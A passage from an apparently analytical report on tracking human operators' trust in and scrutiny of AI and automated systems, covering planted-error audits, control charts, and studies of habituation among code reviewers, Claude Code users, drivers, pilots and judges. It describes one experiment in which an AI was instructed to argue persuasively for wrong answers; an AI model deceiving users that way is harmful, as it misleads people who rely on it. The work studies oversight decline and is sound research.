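Operators should know that their employer plants errors, but not when. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored them. Secrecy wouldn't last anyway, because the first debriefing would reveal the practice.

Consent counts for less at work than in a laboratory, since an employee who needs the job can't freely refuse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Before testing starts, the employer should therefore agree on written rules with the operators and any union or other representatives they have. The rules should cover what the software records, who sees individual results, how long the employer keeps them, and what happens after a low score.

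Punishing low scores is often unfair because an operator can score low by chance. Suppose an operator catches 80% of planted errors on average and sees 20 a month, and anyone who catches fewer than 70% in a month receives a warning. This operator has about a 9% chance of a warning in any month and a 66% chance of at least one in a year. A rule that acts on each month's score, like the TSA's, needs enough planted errors per month to avoid this.

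Punishing operators can also ruin the measurement. Mitchell and colleagues note that monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, under which measures tend to become less useful once people treat them as targets. Operators who fear for their jobs have good reason to reject more outputs, share descriptions of planted errors and look for signs of planting instead of real errors. Constant testing is also stressful. In a book quoted by Inside Higher Ed, Shawna Malvini Redden writes that regular assessments can give airport officers "some on-the-job paranoia". The TSA changed its annual certification tests after officers complained that parts of them caused needless anxiety and affected their performance.

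The fairest arrangement is probably to use an individual's results only to offer help, such as a break, practice on the errors they missed or a lighter workload. Operators should be able to see and dispute each planted error they missed, because some supposed errors will prove defensible. If a whole team's catch rate falls, the employer should look first at staffing and time per case, which individual operators can't control.

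The test can also affect patients, clients and customers, who usually won't know about it. A planted error must not delay an urgent case or remain in anyone's record. If the organisation can't guarantee that, it should test operators on invented cases mixed into their normal queue.

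## Following trust and reliability together over months

An organisation can see whether trust tracks reliability only over several periods, so it has to repeat both the audits and the forecasts for the same operators. Published research offers few models for this because most studies of AI-assisted decisions cover a single session, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out. It describes one field study, by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognising its imperfections.

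A workable record has one row per operator, period and type of case. Each row holds the audited reliability with its margin of error, the operator's forecast, their over-reliance and under-reliance, the number of cases they have handled so far, and the system's version. The forecast and the audit must cover the same period. If operators give their forecast on 1 January and the audit covers January to March, they will seem slow to respond to changes that hadn't happened when they answered. It is better to ask for the forecast at the end of the quarter, before operators see the audit, and to tell them to assume that the system and the cases stay the same.

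### The gap, the slope and the lag

The gap is still E − R, the operator's estimate minus the audited reliability. The slope is the average change in the estimate when reliability changes by one point, which extends responsiveness from two periods to many. The lag is how long the estimate takes to respond to a change in reliability, measured in cases or days.

Suppose one operator's year looks like this:

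| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited reliability (R) | 90% | 94% | 97% | 92% | 93.25% |
| Operator's estimate (E) | 85% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 91.75% |
| Gap (E − R), in points | −5 | −4 | −2 | +5 | −1.5 |

The operator trusted the system too little for three quarters and too much in the fourth, when reliability fell. In that quarter they expected 3 errors in 100 outputs and the system made 8. A manager who saw only the average gap of −1.5 points would miss this change and think the operator slightly too sceptical. The organisation should therefore report each quarter's gap with its sign, as well as the average gap ignoring sign, which is 4 points here.

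The slope is also misleading. A straight line through the four points has a slope of 0.98, close to the ideal of 1, even though the estimate rose in the only quarter when reliability fell. Four points are also far too few to estimate the slope precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.6 to 5.6.

The operator's estimates match reliability much more closely when each is compared with the quarter before. The last three estimates were 90, 95 and 97, and reliability in the preceding quarters was 90, 94 and 97. The operator may be tracking reliability one quarter late, but the numbers would look much the same if their trust were growing with experience regardless of how the system performed. The next quarter's estimate would help distinguish these explanations, because it should drop to about 92 if the operator is a quarter late and stay at 97 or above if their trust is drifting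 upward.

An operator's estimate could also stay at 97% because they miss errors. If the system is right 92% of the time and the operator misses 5 of every 8 errors, they notice only 3 failures in every 100 cases. Unless they also mistake correct outputs for errors, their estimate will settle at 97%, the true reliability plus the 5% residual failure rate from missed errors. More experience won't close that gap, but showing them the audit might. Their catch rate would show whether this explanation fits.

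### How long trust takes to respond

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant had a lagged effect on operators' trust, spread over several trials.

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, give a way to express the lag as a number of cases. They reanalysed experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After every case, the students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. When the aid's reliability changed without warning, their estimates on average moved toward the true reliability, but late and not all the way.

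The researchers compared several models of how people learn. A simple one is:

- new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. After n cases, a share (1 − α)ⁿ of the original gap remains. The model that fitted best overall has a slow learning rate, which averaged 0.01 to 0.04 across the experimental conditions, and a fast one that takes over when recent results differ sharply from expectations. At a rate of 0.03, a person takes about 23 cases to adjust halfway to a change in reliability, and at 0.01 about 69. Operators at work rarely learn the right answer in every case. If they learn it in one case in 20, the adjustment that took 23 cases takes about 460.

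Some people may not respond to changes in reliability at all. Among the students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. A team's average slope can therefore hide operators whose own slope is zero.

The choice of question may also matter. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 online workers who each used an automated aid for 300 cases. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" didn't change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people's tendency to switch to its answer rose in the group whose aid improved and fell in the other. Neither trend was significant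 alone, although the difference between them was. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then gave people feedback after every case, and trust ratings still didn't follow reliability. The group that started with a reliable aid reported higher trust throughout.

These results are a good reason to calculate separate slopes for forecasts, trust ratings and reliance. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, trust ratings and accuracy estimates correlated at 0.87, which suggests that a forecast measures much of what a rating measures, but the two may still change differently over a year.

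Quarterly surveys can't measure a lag of a few weeks. After a known update, the organisation can ask operators for extra forecasts after they have handled 50, 100, 200 and 400 more cases. It should ask only a random subset of operators, because rating trust can itself increase reliance.

### Comparing each operator with themselves

Suppose half of a team expects 95 correct outputs in 100 and the other half expects 85. If the sceptics leave, the team's average estimate rises from 90 to 95 although nobody has changed their mind. Tracking each operator's own estimate over time avoids mistaking a change in the team's membership for a change in trust.

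It doesn't fully solve the problem of people leaving, because those who stay may respond differently from those who left. The organisation should keep the leavers' data and compare their last forecasts and catch rates with everyone else's. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that long controlled studies lose participants, attract only willing ones, and may change people's behaviour because they know they are being observed. An employer that logs decisions for the whole team avoids relying on volunteers, but its operators still know they are being observed.

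Operators with the same average trust can differ in how much their trust changes with reliability. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, older and younger adults gave similar trust ratings on average, but the younger adults lowered theirs more when the automation failed.

Experience should be measured separately from the date, because after three months one operator may have handled 3,000 cases and another 300. A new liability rule or a software update affects everyone on the same date, whereas learning depends on how many cases each person has handled. If everyone starts on the same day and works at the same pace, no analysis can separate these effects, so it helps to stagger the start dates. Case counts also don't account for forgetting. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, left one or two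 days between simulated drives because memory fades fastest in roughly the first 30 hours. An operator who returns from three months' leave has the same case count but may not remember where the system tends to fail, so the log should include the time since their last case.

Tracking how operators treat human work alongside AI work shows whether they are changing how they treat the AI or how they treat all work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, for example, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared approvals of AI agents' code with approvals of human-written code in the same repositories. If the approval rate rises by 10 percentage points for AI work and 4 for human work, about 6 points of the rise are specific to the AI. This assumes that the human work itself hasn't changed, which is harder to defend once colleagues use AI to produce it.

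Old cases with known answers can provide another comparison. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend having AI judges, which are models that grade another AI's output, rescore a fixed set of cases, and pairing the results with clinicians' reviews of new ones. The fixed set can show that the judge has changed, but not whether it is still accurate on the current mix of cases. The same approach would work for human operators, except that they may remember the cases, so the organisation needs several sets of similar difficulty.

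The organisation can calculate each gap separately for each type of case, then average the results using the same weights every quarter, so that a change in the mix of cases doesn't look like a change in trust. Cases within a type can also become harder, so independent reviewers should rate the difficulty of a sample.

When the model changes, the reliability series starts again but the trust series continues, because operators bring their old expectations to the new version. An update also makes it possible to test whether reliability affects trust. Benk and Sokol note that, in research on automation, trust counts as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so showing that trust and reliability rise together isn't enough. If a random half of the operators gets the update a month early and it changes reliability, their forecasts should change before everyone else's.

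### Growth models

A growth model fits a curve to each operator's answers and estimates how much the curves differ. A simple version is:

- E = a + s × R + b × log₂(cases handled)

Here a sets the operator's general level of trust, s is the slope on reliability, and b is how many points the estimate changes each time the operator's experience doubles, if reliability stays the same. A positive b therefore indicates upward drift. The model assumes that operators' values cluster around a team average, so a few odd answers from one person have less effect on that person's curve. The model would be useless for the single operator in the example, who supplied four data points, but could work for 20 operators over two years.

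Growth models work well for detecting slow change across a team if the curve has roughly the right shape. A logarithmic curve allows trust to change quickly at first and then level off. That fits an earlier study that Nkusi and colleagues cite, in which drivers' trust in a simpler assistance system settled by the fifth of ten drives. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* summarises research finding that trust tends to fall faster after failures than it rises after successes, so analysts may need separate slopes for falling and rising reliability.

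False alarms come mainly from testing many people. If an analyst tests 20 operators at the usual 5% level, about one will seem to drift by chance. An operator's answers also resemble their earlier ones, and a model that treats the answers as independent will produce more false alarms.

### Control charts

A growth model needs many periods of data, so it may identify a problem only after a year. A control chart checks each new result as it arrives. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from normal and signals a problem when the total passes a set limit.

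Suppose an operator normally misses 4 of 20 planted errors a month, and the organisation wants to know if this rises to 6. Each month it updates a running total:

- new total = old total + misses − 5, or zero if the result is negative

The 5 subtracted from each month's misses is halfway between the normal number of misses and the number that would cause concern. The alarm sounds when the running total reaches 5. Five months with 6 misses each would add 1 a month and raise the total from 0 to 5, although no single month looks alarming.

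The earlier rule, which warned anyone who caught fewer than 70% of planted errors in a month, is quicker but gives many more false alarms:

| | Fewer than 70% caught in one month | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a false alarm, true catch rate still 80% | 12 months | 72 months |
| Average time to detect a fall to 70% | 2.6 months | 5 months |

Even with the CUSUM, a team of 20 should expect about three false alarms a year. Before choosing a chart, organisations should decide how many false alarms they can investigate. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) reports that statisticians similarly fix the average time to a false alarm first, then compare how quickly different charts detect changes of various sizes.

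A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports 48 test runs, each with a deliberate change partway through. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. However, the chart detected 38 of the 48 changes instead of 41, and the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring windows.

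A wrong baseline can make a chart unreliable. Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn that badly chosen settings can cause false alarms and long delays. If this operator's normal catch rate were really 75%, the chart would give a false alarm about once a year instead of once in six years. The baseline should therefore be based on several months of stable data and adjusted for the difficulty of each month's planted errors. If they are hard enough that the operator would normally miss 6, the organisation should subtract 7 that month instead of 5. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a risk-adjusted CUSUM of this kind for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge.

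An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the organisation should check the system's version, the case mix and the workload before concluding that the operator has become careless.

### CRiDiT

Software can also estimate both trust and trustworthiness while people work. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot called CRiDiT (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust) to do this. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and it recorded 144 steps. Each person had only one session, so the study tests the method but doesn't show how trust changes over months.

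At each step, CRiDiT calculated two scores from 0 to 1, one for the participant's trust and one for the system's trustworthiness. The trust score depended mostly on whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answers, and slightly on their ratings. For the trustworthiness score, a researcher judged each notable event, such as a fault or a correction, and the software combined these judgments. The researchers added faults to some answers without telling participants. If the two scores differed by more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, CRiDiT recorded over-trust or under-trust and displayed a message.

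In one legal session, a fault cut the system's trustworthiness score from 0.73 to 0.49. The human score stayed at 0.88, then fell to 0.65 one step later. We can infer little about the participant from this delay, because CRiDiT updated the system's score before the participant saw the faulty answer and the human score afterwards. Across all sessions, the human score didn't change after 16 of 25 drops in the system's score. Some participants may have missed the faults, but the measure is so indirect that it is hard to be sure.

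The gap was outside the allowed range on 103 of the 144 steps, partly because of the starting values. CRiDiT set the system's initial score at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Participants' initial scores, from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658, so every session began in "under-trust" before anyone had used the chatbot. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting score should come from evidence about the task at hand, or that the software should report no gap until it has enough evidence.

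They also set the strictest threshold for legal work because they considered it the riskiest. Legal sessions still triggered the fewest alerts (64% of steps, compared with 82% for finance) because the gaps there happened to be smaller. They suggest basing alerts on the usual size of the gaps or on the uncertainty of the estimates.

Participants' own badly written prompts could lower the system's score, and the gap between the human and system scores didn't show which one was wrong. No one has established that 0.8 on one scale means the same as 0.8 on the other. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but by raising the system's score, and in three of the six the human score rose too. An organisation that compares forecasts with random audits avoids mismatched scales, but gets its results every month or quarter instead of at every step.

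### Rival explanations for rising reliance

Suppose operators approve more of the AI's outputs every quarter. At least five explanations could account for it, and each predicts something different in the other data:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| The AI improved | Blind audits find fewer errors in cases of the same type and difficulty |
| The cases became easier | Approvals stay level within each type and difficulty, while the share of easy cases grows |
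| Workload increased | Approvals rise most in busy weeks, and usually for human-produced work too |
| Selection | The rise shrinks or disappears when each operator is compared only with themselves, or when operators can't choose which cases go to the AI |
| Operators scrutinise less | Catch rates fall for errors of constant difficulty, and operators open fewer sources, with workload unchanged |

Workload and reduced scrutiny are the hardest to separate, because busy operators scrutinise less. An organisation can give randomly chosen operators fewer cases for a few weeks and see whether their catch rates recover. If they do, the organisation needs more staff or a smaller queue. If they don't, the operators may have changed how they work.

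A rise in approvals can have several causes at once. Suppose approvals rise from 85% to 93% over a year in which audits show reliability rising from 90% to 94%. The AI's improvement could explain much of the rise. But suppose the operators' catch rate also falls from 80% to 60% on errors of the same difficulty. The AI then makes 40% fewer errors by the end of the year, but the number that get past the operators rises from 2 to 2.4 per 100 outputs, so slightly more errors reach the people who depend on the work.

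## How reliance drifts after early successes

Operators often rely on a system more as they gain experience with it. This is drift only if the system's reliability hasn't risen to match, and most long-running studies didn't measure reliability. Their figures are still useful, especially when another feature of the study, such as a system that didn't change, limits the possible explanations for the increase.

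### Approvals of AI-written code

People who review AI agents' code for open-source projects approve more of it as they gain experience. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews written over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) at least 10 times. The share of reviews that approved the code rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest.

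When the researchers divided the reviews into tenths by experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. This larger rise is the same trend measured from end to end. Approval averaged about 29% across the first five tenths and about 37% across the last five.

Of the reviews in the last tenth, 42% were approvals, about half were comments without a verdict, and only 5.6% asked for changes, down from 11.2% in the first tenth. Someone who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of one in three, so the rate could rise simply because agents' code needed fewer rounds of discussion.

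Between January and June 2025, reviewers' approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% to about 39%, while their approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. But improvements in the agents would produce the same pattern, and the four main agents all received updates during the year. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers' experience explains the trend better than the date does, which would count against that explanation. This evidence is weak because each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate the two effects.

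The main evidence for reduced scrutiny is that reviewers also commented less on particular lines of code. These comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation (inspecting less after repeated good experiences) better than a justified rise in trust.

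However, the rise in approvals could explain much of the fall in comments, since a reviewer who approves code usually has less to say about it. If approvals never had comments and other reviews had as many as before, the fall in reviews that didn't approve the code, from 72.1% to 57.6% of the total, would cut the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81. Real approvals sometimes have comments, so this overstates the effect, but the comment count is still a poor measure of how carefully people read. The time from submission to review, whose median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, is also a poor measure because most of it was probably spent waiting.

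Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents really improved. To see how much this matters, suppose that 40% of early submissions were sound, and that reviewers approved 60% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. Two different changes would then produce the same rise in approvals:

| | Early | Late, if the code improved | Late, if reviewers became lenient |
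|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions that are sound | 40% | 54% | 40% |
| Flawed submissions approved (over-reliance) | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Approval rate | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| Flawed submissions approved, per 100 reviewed | 6 | 5 | 13 |

In this example, about 12% of the late approvals are flawed in one case and 35% in the other. Auditing 100 approved submissions would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

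### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

Users of coding agents can also stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also stopped the agent mid-work more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

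Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which can be effective oversight if they are watching.

Experienced users may instead have largely stopped watching, and interruptions may replace only a little of the lost checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had already received enough help to continue alone.

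Interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approval, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. Those are roughly the figures Anthropic found, yet users in this example supervise each kind of session as they did before. Harder tasks could also raise the interruption rate, because they need more human input.

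The increase in auto-approval may also have other causes. Claude Code originally required manual approval by default, so new users may have taken time to find the setting they wanted. The experienced users were also unusually active. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start, in which case the curve exaggerates how much individuals changed.

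Anthropic's data on its own staff give some support to the idea that the extra trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Reliance and performance at least rose together, although the success rate is based on Claude's own judgments of the sessions. But among all users, the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests growing trust as one of several others.

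Manual approval may never have been much of a check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate may be appropriate, but it doesn't show whether users refuse the dangerous ones. The new default also makes older and newer records hard to compare, because an organisation that tracked auto-approval across the change could mistake the new setting for growing trust.

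### Drivers whose cars stayed the same

Drift is easier to identify when the system doesn't change. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab gave volunteers cars with partial automation for about a month. Partial automation controls speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

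Ten volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The researchers found errors in their video coding, recoded the footage, and set aside the results for a second car model. A 17-fold increase can still leave a behavior uncommon if it was very rare at the start, and ten volunteers are too few to show how large the effect is among drivers generally.

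In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found that taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone became more likely with Pilot Assist relative to manual driving. With adaptive cruise control alone, which manages speed and distance but not steering, disengagement stayed similar to manual driving or lower, so drivers seem to have relaxed most with the system that automated more of the driving. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, because the researchers compared the volunteers with themselves driving manually. People who know a camera is filming them may behave well at first and relax later, but that should affect their manual driving too.

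Reliance doesn't always rise over a month of use. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 Volvo drivers, split into three groups because the car received software updates during the three-year project. In the first two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group showed no such increase, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. Measuring only change would miss this problem. The third group had newer software and its members did a lot of highway driving, so the study can't show why they were so distracted from the start.

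A related experiment, with 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, shows how a safety indicator can improve while attention gets worse. The car reminded drivers to apply slight force to the wheel and gave stronger warnings if they didn't respond. From the first week to the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond just in time. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. The 64% is imprecise because only 72 warnings escalated in about 12,000 miles. Still, the same thing could easily happen to operators who have to click a box confirming that they have read each output.

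None of these studies measured crashes, so they can't show how much danger the drift added. Drivers may also have learned which roads the system handled well, but that wouldn't justify eating or using a phone, because the system needed supervision on every road. These studies are still the strongest evidence that reliance rises without a matching rise in reliability.

### When people rely heavily from the start

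The third Volvo group isn't the only one that relied heavily on a system before it had much of a record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's record. In the first three, US psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for a particular answer, whether it was true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

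The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation:

| | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

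With feedback, people relied less on an AI that had been wrong. Without it, the AI's record made no significant difference.

Participants in the bottom two rows had started with the right answer, so the AI was wrong in the fifth conversation even if it had been right in the previous four. The 48% and 38% are therefore both rates of over-reliance. The 10-point difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people prefer an AI that is always wrong.

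Participants without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted 81% of its right answers but only 48% of its wrong ones. Yet they were no less willing to follow the AI in the fifth conversation after rejecting some of its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. An operator could similarly reject several errors while treating each as an isolated slip.

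Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, which gave feedback to adults recruited online, 83% of those who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in the first conversation. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, not a significant increase. But the AI was usually right in those first conversations, which inflated the baseline. In the final conversation, it was equally likely to be right or wrong. When the researchers used a baseline with the same even odds, adoption rose from 74% to 90%, which was only just significant (p = 0.04).

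The third experiment gives clearer evidence that early success can raise reliance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Among confident participants whose AI had always been right, 67% of those whose feedback had confirmed this gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in the fifth conversation, compared with 38% of those without feedback. With about 50 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 10 and 48 percentage points. Some of it may come from self-doubt, because the feedback also told participants that they had been confidently wrong on two of the first four questions.

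Five short conversations in one session can't show what happens over months of work. Participants also had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and the AI was deliberately trying to persuade them, which would make its errors harder to resist than ordinary mistakes. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to operators. The experiments are better evidence that exposure without feedback does little to correct initial overreliance.

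### Successes and failures that people can see

F-16 pilots began cautiously with an automated safety system, and their trust rose as they heard about its successes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System briefly takes control of the aircraft when it detects that a crash into the ground is imminent. The US Air Force introduced it in September 2014 and began a four-year study of pilots' trust, as Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, reported at the time. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three years of surveys and interviews:

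| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. If so, most of those who trusted it highly in the third year had never experienced a takeover themselves. They had heard about the system from colleagues. Lyons describes a video of the system saving a student pilot as the tipping point. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off.

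In an organisation that uses AI, news of one dramatic success or failure could change every operator's trust in the same week, so an analyst shouldn't treat twenty forecasts that moved together as twenty independent judgments of the system.

It's harder to say whether the pilots' growing trust was justified. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded from first-year interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. If moderate trust was appropriate then, very high trust two years later was appropriate only if the system had improved or pilots had learned something important about it. Both are plausible, because engineers used the study's findings to improve the system, and pilots came to understand it and practised with a related recovery function. But Lyons gives no yearly rates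 of correct and mistaken activations to compare with the pilots' trust. The number of participants also fell, so the later pilots may simply have been a more trusting group.

The study found changes in what pilots thought of the system and one change in how they used it. Chevrons on the display warn that the system is about to act. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). Ho and colleagues had noted in the first year that such a cue could change how pilots fly. A pilot who treats the warning as a guide to how low they can go is relying on the system in a new way, which a trust survey might not reveal.

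Judges in Kentucky came to rely less on an automated tool over time. The tool scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. A 2011 state law required judges to consider the score and made release without a money bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could still overrule it.

Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the law's effects wore off as judges returned to their old habits. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020).

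The share of defendants who were released changed much less, because many could have paid bail anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose from 63% to 67% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, then fell below its pre-law level within a couple of years. The release rate would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default, but the median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. The statewide average describes few judges well, because some released more than 70% of these defendants without a money bond and others almost none.

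Judges may have drifted away from the tool partly because of which errors they see. Stevenson and Doleac point out that Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and that voters are commonly thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime. Those voters may never notice when a judge detains someone harmless. The judge can't easily find out either, because a detained defendant has no chance to show that release would have been safe. Judges therefore see the tool's failures when they follow its advice to release someone, but miss many of its successes because they overruled it. A judge could lose confidence in the tool even if its accuracy hadn't changed.

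This explanation isn't certain. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so some judges may have been reacting to real problems. Others may have thought the scores accurate but disagreed with the legislature about who should go free. Nobody measured their trust, so the evidence shows only that their reliance fell. In New Jersey, jail populations fell sharply after a broader bail reform that included a risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac note that the governor appoints the state's judges, and that two successive governors supported reform. This fits the idea that incentives matter, though the two states' reforms differed in other ways.

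### Distinguishing a rise from a high start

Early success seems most likely to raise reliance when people start out cautious and can tell that the system succeeded, as the F-16 pilots could. For the Volvo drivers, though, a few weeks without anything going wrong may have been enough. The same may be true of AI operators who don't notice a system's errors.

Where people already rely heavily on a system, early success can add little. The danger is that their reliance won't fall when it should, and an organisation that looks only for a rise will miss it. Suppose a system makes 4 errors in every 100 outputs, and two teams supervise it for a year:

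| | Catch rate, first month | Catch rate, twelfth month | Errors missed per 100 outputs, twelfth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 90% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Team B | 55% | 55% | 1.8 |

A control chart that used each team's first few months as the baseline could flag Team A but would probably not flag Team B, even though Team B misses almost twice as many errors. The organisation therefore needs a minimum catch rate that applies from the first month, as well as a chart to detect decline.

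If audits show that Team A's operators have become overconfident, reminding them of recent errors may restore some of their earlier caution. Team B's operators may never have had good reason to doubt the system, so they should see audited examples of its errors from their first week. Feedback may not be enough where operators can't judge the work themselves. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants who were unsure of their own answer still followed the AI 61% of the time after learning it had been wrong four times in a row.

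## How checking declines during long error-free runs

Operators who rarely see errors have little to remind them to look for any. In the early 1990s, psychologists began testing how this affects checking. The worry at the time was that pilots would stop watching their automated cockpits.

### Constant and variable reliability

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a simple flight simulator in four sessions totalling two hours. Participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. In every 10-minute block, 16 faults pushed a gauge away from its normal position. The software corrected most of them, and participants had to notice and correct the rest.

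For one group, the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 of 16 for the others. For a second group, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's misses they caught in the first block, but they did in every later one. After four blocks, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the misses, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low.

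*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal version, reports two experiments with a total of 40 people. When people had several tasks, which is more like most jobs, the gap in failure detection between constant and variable reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the software's reliability varied.

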